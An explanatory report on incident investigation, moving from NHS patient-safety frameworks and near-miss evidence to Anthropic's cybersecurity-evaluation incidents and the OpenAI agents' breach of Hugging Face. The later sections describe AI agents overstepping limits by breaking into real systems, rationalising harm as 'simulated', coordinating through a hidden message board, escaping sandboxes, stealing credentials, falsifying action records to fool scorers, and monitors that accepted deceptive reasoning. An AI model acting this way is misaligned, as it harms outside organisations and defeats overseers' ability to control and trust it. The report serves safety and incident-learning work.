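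In August 2022, the NHS published a replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF), which became mandatory for trusts in autumn 2023. National rules still require trusts to investigate some events. Each trust plans which other events to investigate, based on what it can learn from them, and can use quicker methods, such as a structured team discussion, for the rest. A trust that already understands why patients fall on its wards can therefore spend its time fixing the problem instead of investigating every fall.

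A trust could use this freedom to avoid investigating events that would embarrass it. Publishing explicit criteria in advance for choosing events would make this harder.

### What the first evaluations found

Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, studied one large mental health trust. The trust completed 28 full investigations in the year before it adopted PSIRF, but only seven in the later year they studied. They compared all seven later reports with seven randomly chosen earlier ones.

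| | Before PSIRF | Under PSIRF |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality score, out of 2 | 1.09 | 1.73 |
| Recommendations in seven reports | 57 | 136 |
| Administrative actions, such as training and policies | 47 (82%) | 121 (89%) |
| Design changes | 8 (14%) | 14 (10%) |
| Removing or replacing the hazard | 2 (4%) | 1 (1%) |

The reports improved, especially in how they involved patients and families, although the scoring tool was designed for the new kind of report. The recommendations did not get stronger. They included a few more design changes than before, but many more policies and reminders.

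The rise from 82 to 89 per cent could easily be due to chance or to differences between the two sets of events. All seven of the later investigations concerned homicides or other non-accidental deaths, while the earlier ones included a medication error and a physical illness. An engineering solution is harder to find for a suicide in the community than for a drug mix-up. But nothing in the study suggests that better analysis leads to stronger fixes by itself.

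A second evaluation comes from England's national health safety investigator, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). In October 2025, HSSIB's *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)* reported that NHS staff welcomed the move away from blame, but many knew the names of the new tools without knowing how to use them. Of the 21,952 people who had enrolled on HSSIB's introductory course by July 2025, 6,598 had completed it. Some trusts had set up teams of trained investigators, while staff at others investigated in their own time. HSSIB interviewed only its own investigators and teachers, so its account of the trusts is an informed impression.

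Neither evaluation measured whether fewer patients were harmed. In *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* (January 2026), Couto and Welch were still awaiting the findings of the national evaluations.

### Passing lessons on

Lessons often fail to reach even the person who reported the problem. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of the NHS before PSIRF. In one survey, only 28 per cent of staff who had filed a report had heard what was done about it, and 60 per cent had seen similar incidents since. Staff who hear nothing back have less reason to report the next near miss.

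Sharing fixes with other hospitals is harder still. England set up a national reporting system in 2003, partly to send out safety alerts, but critics complained that it collected too much and did too little. Peerally and colleagues found that hospitals tend to write action plans for themselves and keep reinventing each other's solutions, and proposed a shared database that describes each fix and the setting in which it was used. The setting matters because a hospital without barcode scanners cannot copy the locked lens store, but it can check whether its own staff bring two lenses into the room.

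Sharing a finding is not enough when the recipient cannot make the fix. A hospital can store two similar-looking drugs on different shelves, but it cannot redesign the packaging. Aviation has a stronger mechanism. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires owners to correct it.

### Checking that a fix works

The American guide says each action should have a deadline and one named person responsible for it, who has the authority and resources to carry it out. It advises against giving the job to a committee. Each action also needs a measure, an expected result and a date for checking it.

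A process measure shows whether people are carrying out an action, and an outcome measure shows whether it works. Suppose a hospital introduces new technology to get staff to use hand gel. For the process measure, *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions*, from the Joint Commission, the main American hospital accreditor, suggests watching 100 patient encounters over a week and expecting staff to use the gel in 95 of them. The outcome measure could be a 20 per cent fall in infections spread by contact between staff and patients. The guidelines require at least one of the two kinds of measure for each action, so a hospital can comply without finding out whether the action worked.

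Outcome measures are of little use for rare events. If a hospital implants the wrong lens about once a year, the chance of a year without an error is e^−1, or 37 per cent, even if the fix does nothing. It would take three years without an error to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from an American association of health-care risk managers, recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days and audits to confirm that staff have kept to the changes for 12 to 18 months. That is a sensible period for checking whether staff still follow a procedure, but at one error a year, there is a 22 per cent chance of 18 months without an error even if the fix does nothing.

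A better check is to test the barrier directly. Someone could use a dummy patient record to try to take the wrong lens out of the locked store, and see whether the store stays locked. They could repeat the test after software updates and at night, when staff are more likely to use workarounds.

Someone other than the person who carried out an action should close it, and should see the test results rather than a note saying the work is complete. England's old framework had outside bodies close investigations, but they emphasized deadlines so heavily that independence alone did not help much. Two dates would be better, one for completing the work and a later one for confirming that the fix still works.

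### Whether near-miss programmes reduce accidents

The most common evidence is that accidents fell after a programme began. The Norwegian company Norsk Hydro reported in the 1990s that injuries causing lost working time had fallen by more than half as near-miss reports increased. Myers and Sutcliffe note in *High reliability organising in healthcare* that American commercial aviation cut fatalities by 95 per cent in two decades. But airlines also got better terrain warnings, engines and training in those decades, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from studying near misses.

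Before-and-after figures can also mislead because organisations often start programmes when things are going badly. Suppose a company averages four accidents a year, has eight by bad luck and then starts a near-miss programme. Even if the programme has no effect, the company should expect about four accidents the next year, and will probably credit the programme with halving them.

Comparing sites avoids some of these problems but introduces others. A 2015 study of English hospitals by Ann-Marie Howell and colleagues found no correlation between the number of incidents staff reported and death rates. Report counts depend on how open staff are as well as how dangerous the hospital is, so this does not show that reporting is useless. The comparison of airlines with their own earlier records was better designed, but it measured how airlines responded to different kinds of event, not the effect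 of introducing a near-miss programme.

A controlled study would introduce the programme at some sites, preferably chosen at random, and not at others. In 2015 Charitini Stavropoulou, Carole Doherty and Paul Tosey reviewed 43 studies of hospital incident reporting systems, which cover both near misses and harmful events. They found some evidence that the systems had changed how hospitals worked, but little evidence that patients were safer as a result.

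The closest thing to a good experiment is a study of workplace inspections. California's safety regulator chose some companies in hazardous industries at random for inspection. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of them with 409 similar companies and reported in 2012 that the inspected companies had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries afterwards. This supports the general idea of finding hazards before they hurt someone. But inspectors can impose fines, which a near-miss programme usually cannot, and the study measured ordinary injuries rather than disasters.

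Nobody is likely to run such an experiment on disasters, because they are too rare. Suppose each plant has a serious accident once a century on average, and a near-miss programme halves the rate. A study would need about 68 accidents to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual statistical threshold. That would take roughly 450 plants with the programme and 450 without it, followed for ten years. With 20 plants in each group over the same period, researchers should expect one accident with the programme and two without it, which is too few to judge whether the programme works.

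Researchers could instead study more frequent events that instruments record automatically, such as aircraft flying too close together. This works only if those events share causes with the accidents that matter, and the evidence on common causes is mixed.

For now, the case for near-miss programmes rests mostly on reasoning and individual examples. If an investigation finds that a valve sticks, engineers don't need a trial of 900 plants to justify replacing it with one that doesn't stick. The case is much weaker for a programme that mostly produces training and reminders.

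### Were high reliability organisations picked for their records?

The research on high reliability organisations has a similar problem because, as Roberts noted, it mostly covers organisations picked for looking reliable. In 2009 Leveson and her colleagues also questioned the test Roberts had proposed, which called an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. They pointed out that a refinery with an explosion every month might still pass, because it would have had so many other opportunities to explode.

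They also doubted that the lessons would carry over to other industries. Air traffic control, for example, keeps large gaps between aircraft so that controllers have time to correct mistakes. Its good record could be due as much to that spacing as to the habits of its staff.

La Porte and Rochlin answered critics in the 1990s by saying that the Berkeley group was describing how some organisations managed exceptionally demanding work, not prescribing how to achieve safety. This is a fair defence of the original fieldwork, because a few well-chosen cases can show that something is possible. But it doesn't justify consultants and regulators in recommending the five habits as though research had shown that they prevent accidents.

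Studying organisations with both good and bad records is a better reply. In 2007 Timothy Vogus and Kathleen Sutcliffe surveyed 1,685 nurses in 125 hospital units about how closely their colleagues followed the five habits. Units with higher scores reported fewer medication errors and patient falls over the next six months. This answers the objection about selection, at least for hospital wards. But the units reported their own errors, and well-staffed wards might have both better habits and fewer falls, so the study does not show that adopting the habits would make a ward safer.

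Sutcliffe herself, writing with Christopher Myers, acknowledges that little is known about how programmes based on the habits have fared in health care. They discuss a Canadian hospital where such a programme had largely taken hold, particularly among nurses, but staff saw much less improvement in deference to expertise. One employee told the researchers, "We definitely don't have a reluctance to simplify", apparently without realising that this reluctance was one of the habits the programme was meant to teach.

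## How Anthropic diagnosed its models' intrusions into real systems

AI developers have far less practice investigating incidents than hospitals or airlines. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests. Over the next six weeks, it revised its explanation for the break-ins.

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer, and using the results to decide what to do next. In a cybersecurity evaluation, developers test an agent's hacking skills by asking it to break into a practice network. The agent's written reasoning is the text it produces between actions, which people can read afterwards.

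In these evaluations, the agent had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional organisation's machine. In its instructions, Anthropic said that the agent had no internet access. But Anthropic had misunderstood the set-up at Irregular, the company that provided the practice networks, and the agent could reach the internet.

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January 2026) | Made its practice target unreachable by accident, tried to quit and could not, then broke into an outside machine and read one person's details | It used up its computing allowance |
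| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for the fictional one, took users' data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed, and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its practice target shut down | It recognised a real company and stopped |

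All four incidents did harm, so they were more than near misses. The Mythos 5 incident was also a near miss for greater harm. Anthropic believes all 15 machines belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware, and the public site's security system removed the package within an hour. If ordinary programmers had installed it first, the model might have collected their credentials too.

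### How the diagnosis changed

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a breach by its own models, and found three of the incidents by the next day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and an alignment failure occurs when a model acts against its developers' intentions. According to the paper, the models attacked real systems because they believed, arguably reasonably, that those systems were part of the exercise.

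By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed two alignment problems alongside the operational one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gave a fuller account on 9 September. The first problem was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The second was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

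Anthropic also withdrew its July claim that the models believed the internet was simulated. It had relied on their written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. It now said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Speed was useful because it let other developers start checking their own tests. But Anthropic could have published just as fast if it had separated facts from inferences, as the investigators of the petrochemical fire did. It could have reported the models' access to the internet as a fact and their belief that it was simulated as an inference.

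The inference persisted after it had been corrected. A day after the September report, Stan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the test environment had accidentally given the model false information and the model had believed it.

Anthropic still thinks that none of this would have happened if the networks had been sealed, and it admits that it had relied largely on that one barrier. The model's own conduct should have been another barrier, and the September report is mainly about why that one failed.

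### The search for other incidents

In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that had led to break-ins. Until then, the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts (the stored records of each run). A random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six.

The AI agents that Anthropic used for the July search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missed set contained the Opus 4.6 incident, the earliest of the four. In that incident, the model had reached the internet by the same path that the internal research model later used. If someone had investigated it in January, they might have found the open connection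 before the other three incidents.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Finding the known cases again was a useful check, but four successes in four attempts are compatible with a miss rate of up to 53 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for the shuttle. The reviewer was also an AI model, and AI reviewers can accept a bad explanation. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions because it accepted the written reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50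 per cent. This weakness did not stop the large search from catching the Mythos 5 incident.

### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

Anthropic's researchers trust written reasoning and follow-up questions more than their other methods because they have the most experience interpreting those two. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the date as 2026. When security scanners installed the package, the model took the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise.

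To test whether this interpretation was biased, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run in isolation. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for only 1 per cent during the run.

Some of that gap is reasonable, because Mythos 5 had been told that it had no internet access. Suppose it started out 99 per cent sure that everything was simulated, and each clue was four times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After one clue, it should still have been 96 per cent sure. After four independent clues, it should have thought the real internet more likely. Mythos 5 saw far more than four. A perfect replica of the internet could explain all of them at once, but that is a strange thing to assume without checking, and Mythos 5 never tested it systematically.

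The internal research model ran tests and concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It judged that 31 per cent of the evidence from those tests pointed to the real internet, whereas a fresh copy of the model judged that 66 per cent did.

Written reasoning is an imperfect record because models do not always write down what influences them. Training models on their written reasoning could make this worse by teaching them to hide their real reasons, so Anthropic tries to avoid it. In August, the company disclosed that it had accidentally trained models this way in a fraction of its training runs.

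Researchers ask follow-up questions by cutting off a transcript partway through and inserting the question as if a person had interrupted the run. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88 per cent of its answers. That share fell to 15 per cent by about the 250th action and to almost zero when it published the package, even though the evidence that the internet was real had been growing throughout.

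The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13 per cent of the time in an ordinary answer, but 27 per cent when told that its answer was a private note. Opus 4.7 usually said that it was authorised to attack the company. When asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that it had no such permission. A pointed question may bring out something the model had not considered, or it may prompt the model to agree, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which.

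### Replaying the transcripts with altered evidence

Anthropic could return a model to the moment before a harmful action, change one piece of evidence, and run it again many times. This method, called resampling, comes close to Woodward's test of a cause. By contrast, crash investigators have only one crash to study, and NASA had only two Artemis flights to compare.

| Model | What the researchers added or changed | What happened in the replays |
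|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but still acted outside the test in about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the machine was on the public internet | It never published the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | It acted against the company in 67%, compared with 69% before |
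| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | It acted against the company in 23%, almost always only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | It never acted against the company |
| Internal research model | Permission to end an impossible task without penalty | It always gave up soon after losing its target |

The three models encountered the same kind of misconfiguration but went wrong for different reasons. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, and the important factor was whether it had permission. Hints that the situation was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote but had little effect on what it did. The internal research model mainly lacked a way to stop. A single remedy would therefore not have worked equally well for all three.

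Resampling also undermined some of Anthropic's optimism. In July, Anthropic had noted that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it recognised a real company, and suggested that more advanced models might respond better, while cautioning that three cases could not establish this. When researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. That it stopped in the original run was probably luck, much like the position of the sun in Dillon and Tinsley's spacecraft experiment.

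The model could still have stopped later. If every ten further actions carried an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 more actions. If one mistaken belief drove all its decisions, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

Another experiment inserted a reminder that the model must not touch anything outside its task. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when it read the reminder immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when there were three turns in between. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. The result casts some doubt on the company's suggestion in July that clearer instructions at the start would probably have kept the models off the internet. Clear instructions might stop a model from starting on the wrong course, which this experiment did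 not test, but they seem a weak barrier once it has started, and the Mythos 5 run lasted for almost 1,900 actions.

Resampling has weaknesses. Researchers cannot imitate the original network perfectly, and in longer replays another Claude model has to invent the result of each action. The replayed model also starts from what the original had already done, which may encourage it to do more of the same. AI graders classified most outcomes, and people could not check them all. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

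### Looking at internal activations

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. Anthropic used one tool that translates activations into ordinary language, and another that measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a particular word.

Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning at 234 actions. At 44 of them (19 per cent), the first tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. The second tool found signs of uncertainty slightly more often in such passages (11.6 per cent) than in comparable ones (8.2 per cent).

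Anthropic calls this evidence weak. The first tool can invent things, and interpreting the 19 per cent requires knowing how often it produces the same description when the environment really is simulated. Some descriptions included the phrase "building a justification for continuing", but that could just be an accurate summary of the text the model was writing. The results are consistent with Mythos 5 having doubts it did not write down, but they would not establish this without the other methods.

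### Rebuilding the incidents as simulations

Each incident involved only a few runs, so Anthropic also built simulated versions that any model could attempt from the start. In one simulation, the only solution lay outside the permitted network. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 per cent and 33 per cent of runs respectively.

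The newer models look better, but in every harmful run the model had written, correctly, that at least some of what it was dealing with was fake. An AI auditor also ran the scenarios and tried to draw out bad behaviour. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would attack real people.

A model may notice that it is being tested and act differently. Engineers who test a heat shield do not have this problem, because the material doesn't behave better or worse in a laboratory. Crash investigators can compare a pilot's memory with the flight recorder. In a transcript, the actions and their results are as dependable as a flight recorder, but the written reasoning is more like a witness statement, even though the model produced it at the time.

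The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) investigated a separate case that helps with both problems. In tests in July 2026, it found that agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The institute says the incident caused no real-world harm, so it was a near miss.

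Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs. An accidental connection cannot explain those nine runs, so they are further evidence against the July diagnosis.

The institute's researchers then ran their own simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right when a model has poor reasons for suspecting a simulation, since it could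 make the same mistake outside a test.

It is less certain that the newer models have really improved. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the newer models' behaviour is due to better training or to greater awareness of being tested.

### What training could not explain

Anthropic looked for a root cause in how it had trained the models but did not find a single one. It concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives rewards for success. If the rewards had taught biased reasoning, such reasoning should have become more common as training went on. But milder forms of it fell from 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's early training episodes to 2.0 per cent of its late ones.

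Some training tasks resembled the incidents more closely. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying, correctly, that the website or application was simulated. Many of these tasks were faulty and could not be completed as intended. Anthropic suspects that training in so many simulations may also lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

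The most revealing finding concerns Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. The company had trained just one of them on impossible tasks, rewarding it only when it accepted failure without trying to get round the obstacle. Staff suspected, on weak evidence, that this training made the model lazy, and employees found the version without it much more usable. That version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Anthropic released it, and now calls dropping the training a mistake.

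This is a good example of what Reason called a latent condition. The people who chose the second version had plausible reasons, and nothing went wrong until a model with no legitimate way to finish its task found an open connection. A later experiment, in which researchers gave a partly trained Mythos 5 more of this kind of training, supports Anthropic's view. The resulting model averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

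Biased reasoning still cannot be the whole explanation. Opus 4.6 was among the worst models on the same scale, with a higher average than Mythos 5. But it took severely harmful actions in only 21 per cent of runs in the simulated version of the incidents, compared with 82 per cent for Mythos 5. The two tests used different scenarios, so they are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that recklessness or something else about Mythos 5 also mattered.

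Anthropic says Mythos 5 performed worse than all the other production models in every simulation. But in tests of whether models would try to leave a sealed environment, Anthropic's own chart shows an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 70 per cent and Mythos 5 at 59 per cent.

Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty tasks that allowed cheating. In one simulation, this model attacked an outside company in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight production models did. The experiment shows that faulty training tasks can produce such behaviour, but not that they caused these incidents. Anthropic does not believe they were the only cause.

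METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. It does not appear to have published any findings on them by early December 2026. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed a different document and worked only from it. The published diagnosis is therefore still largely Anthropic's own. The company has released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to analyse, but in July it withheld the rest to protect the organisations its models had attacked.

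## Warning signs before the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach

The OpenAI breach that prompted Anthropic to search its records happened between 11 and 13 July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the seven weeks before the breach, OpenAI's staff had noticed three warning signs, and each time the agents carried on or soon restarted.

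The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI had cut most of the agents off from the internet and from one another, but they could install software from a package server that OpenAI ran. The server could reach the internet to fetch that software, and many agents shared a login to the server.

### From the first notes to the breach

In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI describes early trouble with tasks that the agents could not finish. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive but had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed, leaving a file behind. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note on the server asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

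| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed, and how they classed it | What OpenAI fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet through the server | An internal team saw both; OpenAI has not said how the team classed them | Nothing that it has reported |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server and scanned the internal network | Responders traced the scanning to an evaluation and found the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Nothing that it has reported |
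| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found an unauthorised administrator account and treated it as a security incident | Rebuilt the server, withdrew the shared login from new work and blocked the known routes |
| 7–8 July | Resumed evaluations, reached the internet by a new route and started a new message board | Apparently nobody | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories | Hugging Face detected an intruder; OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible | Hugging Face shut the agents out |
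| 19–20 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI's staff classed it as unexpected model behaviour, then linked it to Hugging Face | Stopped the evaluation and removed the server from the agents' environment |

The July repair seemed to work at first. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. Evaluations resumed the next day, but agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. Rebuilding the server had wiped the message board as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

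When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had broken in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Four days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins because the intruder had taken them.

### Repairing the server and missing the behaviour

The responders may have repaired a security fault and missed a pattern of model behaviour. The July repairs covered only the server and its logins, not the models, their training or the tasks. OpenAI says the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. It also says the agents that started the new board came from a model trained while the old board was in use. Wiping the server had removed the messages but not what the model had learned.

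This matters because a repair that would cope with an accidental fault is much weaker against many agents looking for the next gap. After the restart, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Suppose there were 20,000, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding another way out. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed is

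1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 0.86.

With a message board, that one agent could then tell the others.

Responders did notice a warning sign on 27 June. They found the message board and connected it to the evaluation, but on-call staff still thought the run could continue. The team in May had also seen agents doing things that OpenAI had tried to prevent, and in July a third group found that someone had taken over the server. Together, these observations showed agents repeatedly getting round their limits and changing their methods. As in the hidden-profile experiments, different people seem to have held separate pieces of the evidence without putting them together.

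A purely technical repair might also have been enough. OpenAI removed the agents' access to the package server after 20 July. Doing so on 5 July would have closed the route they used to reach Hugging Face, whatever anyone thought about the model, so the earlier repair was too narrow even as a security measure. But teams don't usually remove a useful server because of one flaw they know how to block. The best reason to remove it would have been knowing that the agents would keep looking for other flaws.

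The tasks also needed fixing. The evaluation, ExploitGym, asks agents to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board in July, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Some of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible, and agents that cannot succeed honestly have more reason to look for another way. OpenAI could have removed them while it investigated, though this would have made the test less complete.

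### What OpenAI has not explained

The dates, the advice on 27 June and the leaders' ignorance of the message board all come from OpenAI's own account. The claim that different groups held different pieces of information is an inference from that account. OpenAI has not said why the on-call staff thought the run could continue, whether the team in May told anybody, or what evidence people had when they approved the restart. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a blog post, criticizes the technical report for lacking self-reflection, especially about decisions and safety culture. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI also left out the prompt it gave the agents.

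Normalisation of deviance could explain the decision in June, but there is no public evidence that the staff had become used to agents improvising. They may have thought that a network scan was normal in a hacking test, which would have been reasonable. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless.

The message board is different because it was clearly an anomaly, even without hindsight. OpenAI had designed the evaluation so that agents would work separately and without the internet, but they were working together and using the internet. It seems fair to expect the staff to have asked why the agents were talking to each other and to have told whoever was responsible for the models, though not to have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face.

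OpenAI says in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in its summary of the same day it says they "should have". The second wording is more useful because it is a criticism of what people did, although OpenAI hasn't explained what those people ought to have done.

Stopping the June run alone would probably not have prevented the breach. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started in July, and they got out through a previously unknown flaw. A pause would have helped only if somebody had used it to investigate the agents' behaviour.

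OpenAI also says the monitors it now uses to read agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It had such monitors at the time but did not run them on these evaluations. An earlier alert is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques using what it learned from this incident, so they may work less well on the next one.

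### Specialists and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI concluded that behaviour like this does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Recognising it can require specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour).

On 5 July, security engineers could have explained how the agents had taken over the server. Post-training specialists could have checked whether training had rewarded similar behaviour, and OpenAI later found that it had. In one case, an agent with no proper way to set the time on a social media post took control of its machine to do so, and was rewarded. Alignment researchers could have tested whether the model would look for a new route once the old one was closed, and safety staff could have asked who outside the company might be harmed if it found one.

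OpenAI is adding a procedure for misalignment to its incident response plan. The procedure will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also specify which teams must take part, who can pause a run, and who can approve restarting it.

Under its new monitoring system, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity. The most severe alerts page people at any hour. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

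This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas *Columbia*'s engineers had to prove that there was a danger. On 27 June, the responders confirmed that the agents were using a message board, so they could not have dismissed the alert as false. If OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, the rule would have required a pause.

The events of 19 July are a better test of the time limit. A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents used stolen logins to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for that security tool, and at 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account. Even if staff had used up both 30-minute limits, they would have paused the agents by 13:03. This assumes that they would have treated the alert as severe and known which agents to stop. OpenAI is also still building the tools to stop evaluations across the company.

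The rule gives less guidance on restarting, which was probably the most important decision in July. Naming the person who approves a restart should help, but OpenAI has not said what that person must see first. Frequent false alarms could also weaken the rule, just as they led the nurses to stop listening to their pumps. People who are paged every night may start judging alerts "conclusively" false too quickly.

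### Three investigators and 70,000 messages

OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They interviewed nine researchers and worked from more than 70,000 messages and files, as well as about 1,300 transcripts.

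No one person could have read all the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If they averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, the set would total roughly two billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to finish.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The main model in the attack was an internal one that the investigators could not question. METR reports that one analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When an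 attacking agent gave malicious code an innocent description, the analysis agent did not make clear that the description was deceptive. METR found no case of an analysis agent lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed.

The best part of the method was checking whether the data was complete. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them, but could not find most of the agents that had posted about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then invited the team back and supplied a much fuller set, in which the investigators found the agents behind 99 of 100 sampled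 messages. With a sample of that size, the true share could be as low as about 95 per cent, which is still high.

The investigators learned from the extra data, only on their third visit, that agents had falsified the records of some of their own actions. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. The cases were small and obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But if agents can falsify the actions recorded in a transcript, investigators can't trust that record as they would a flight recorder.

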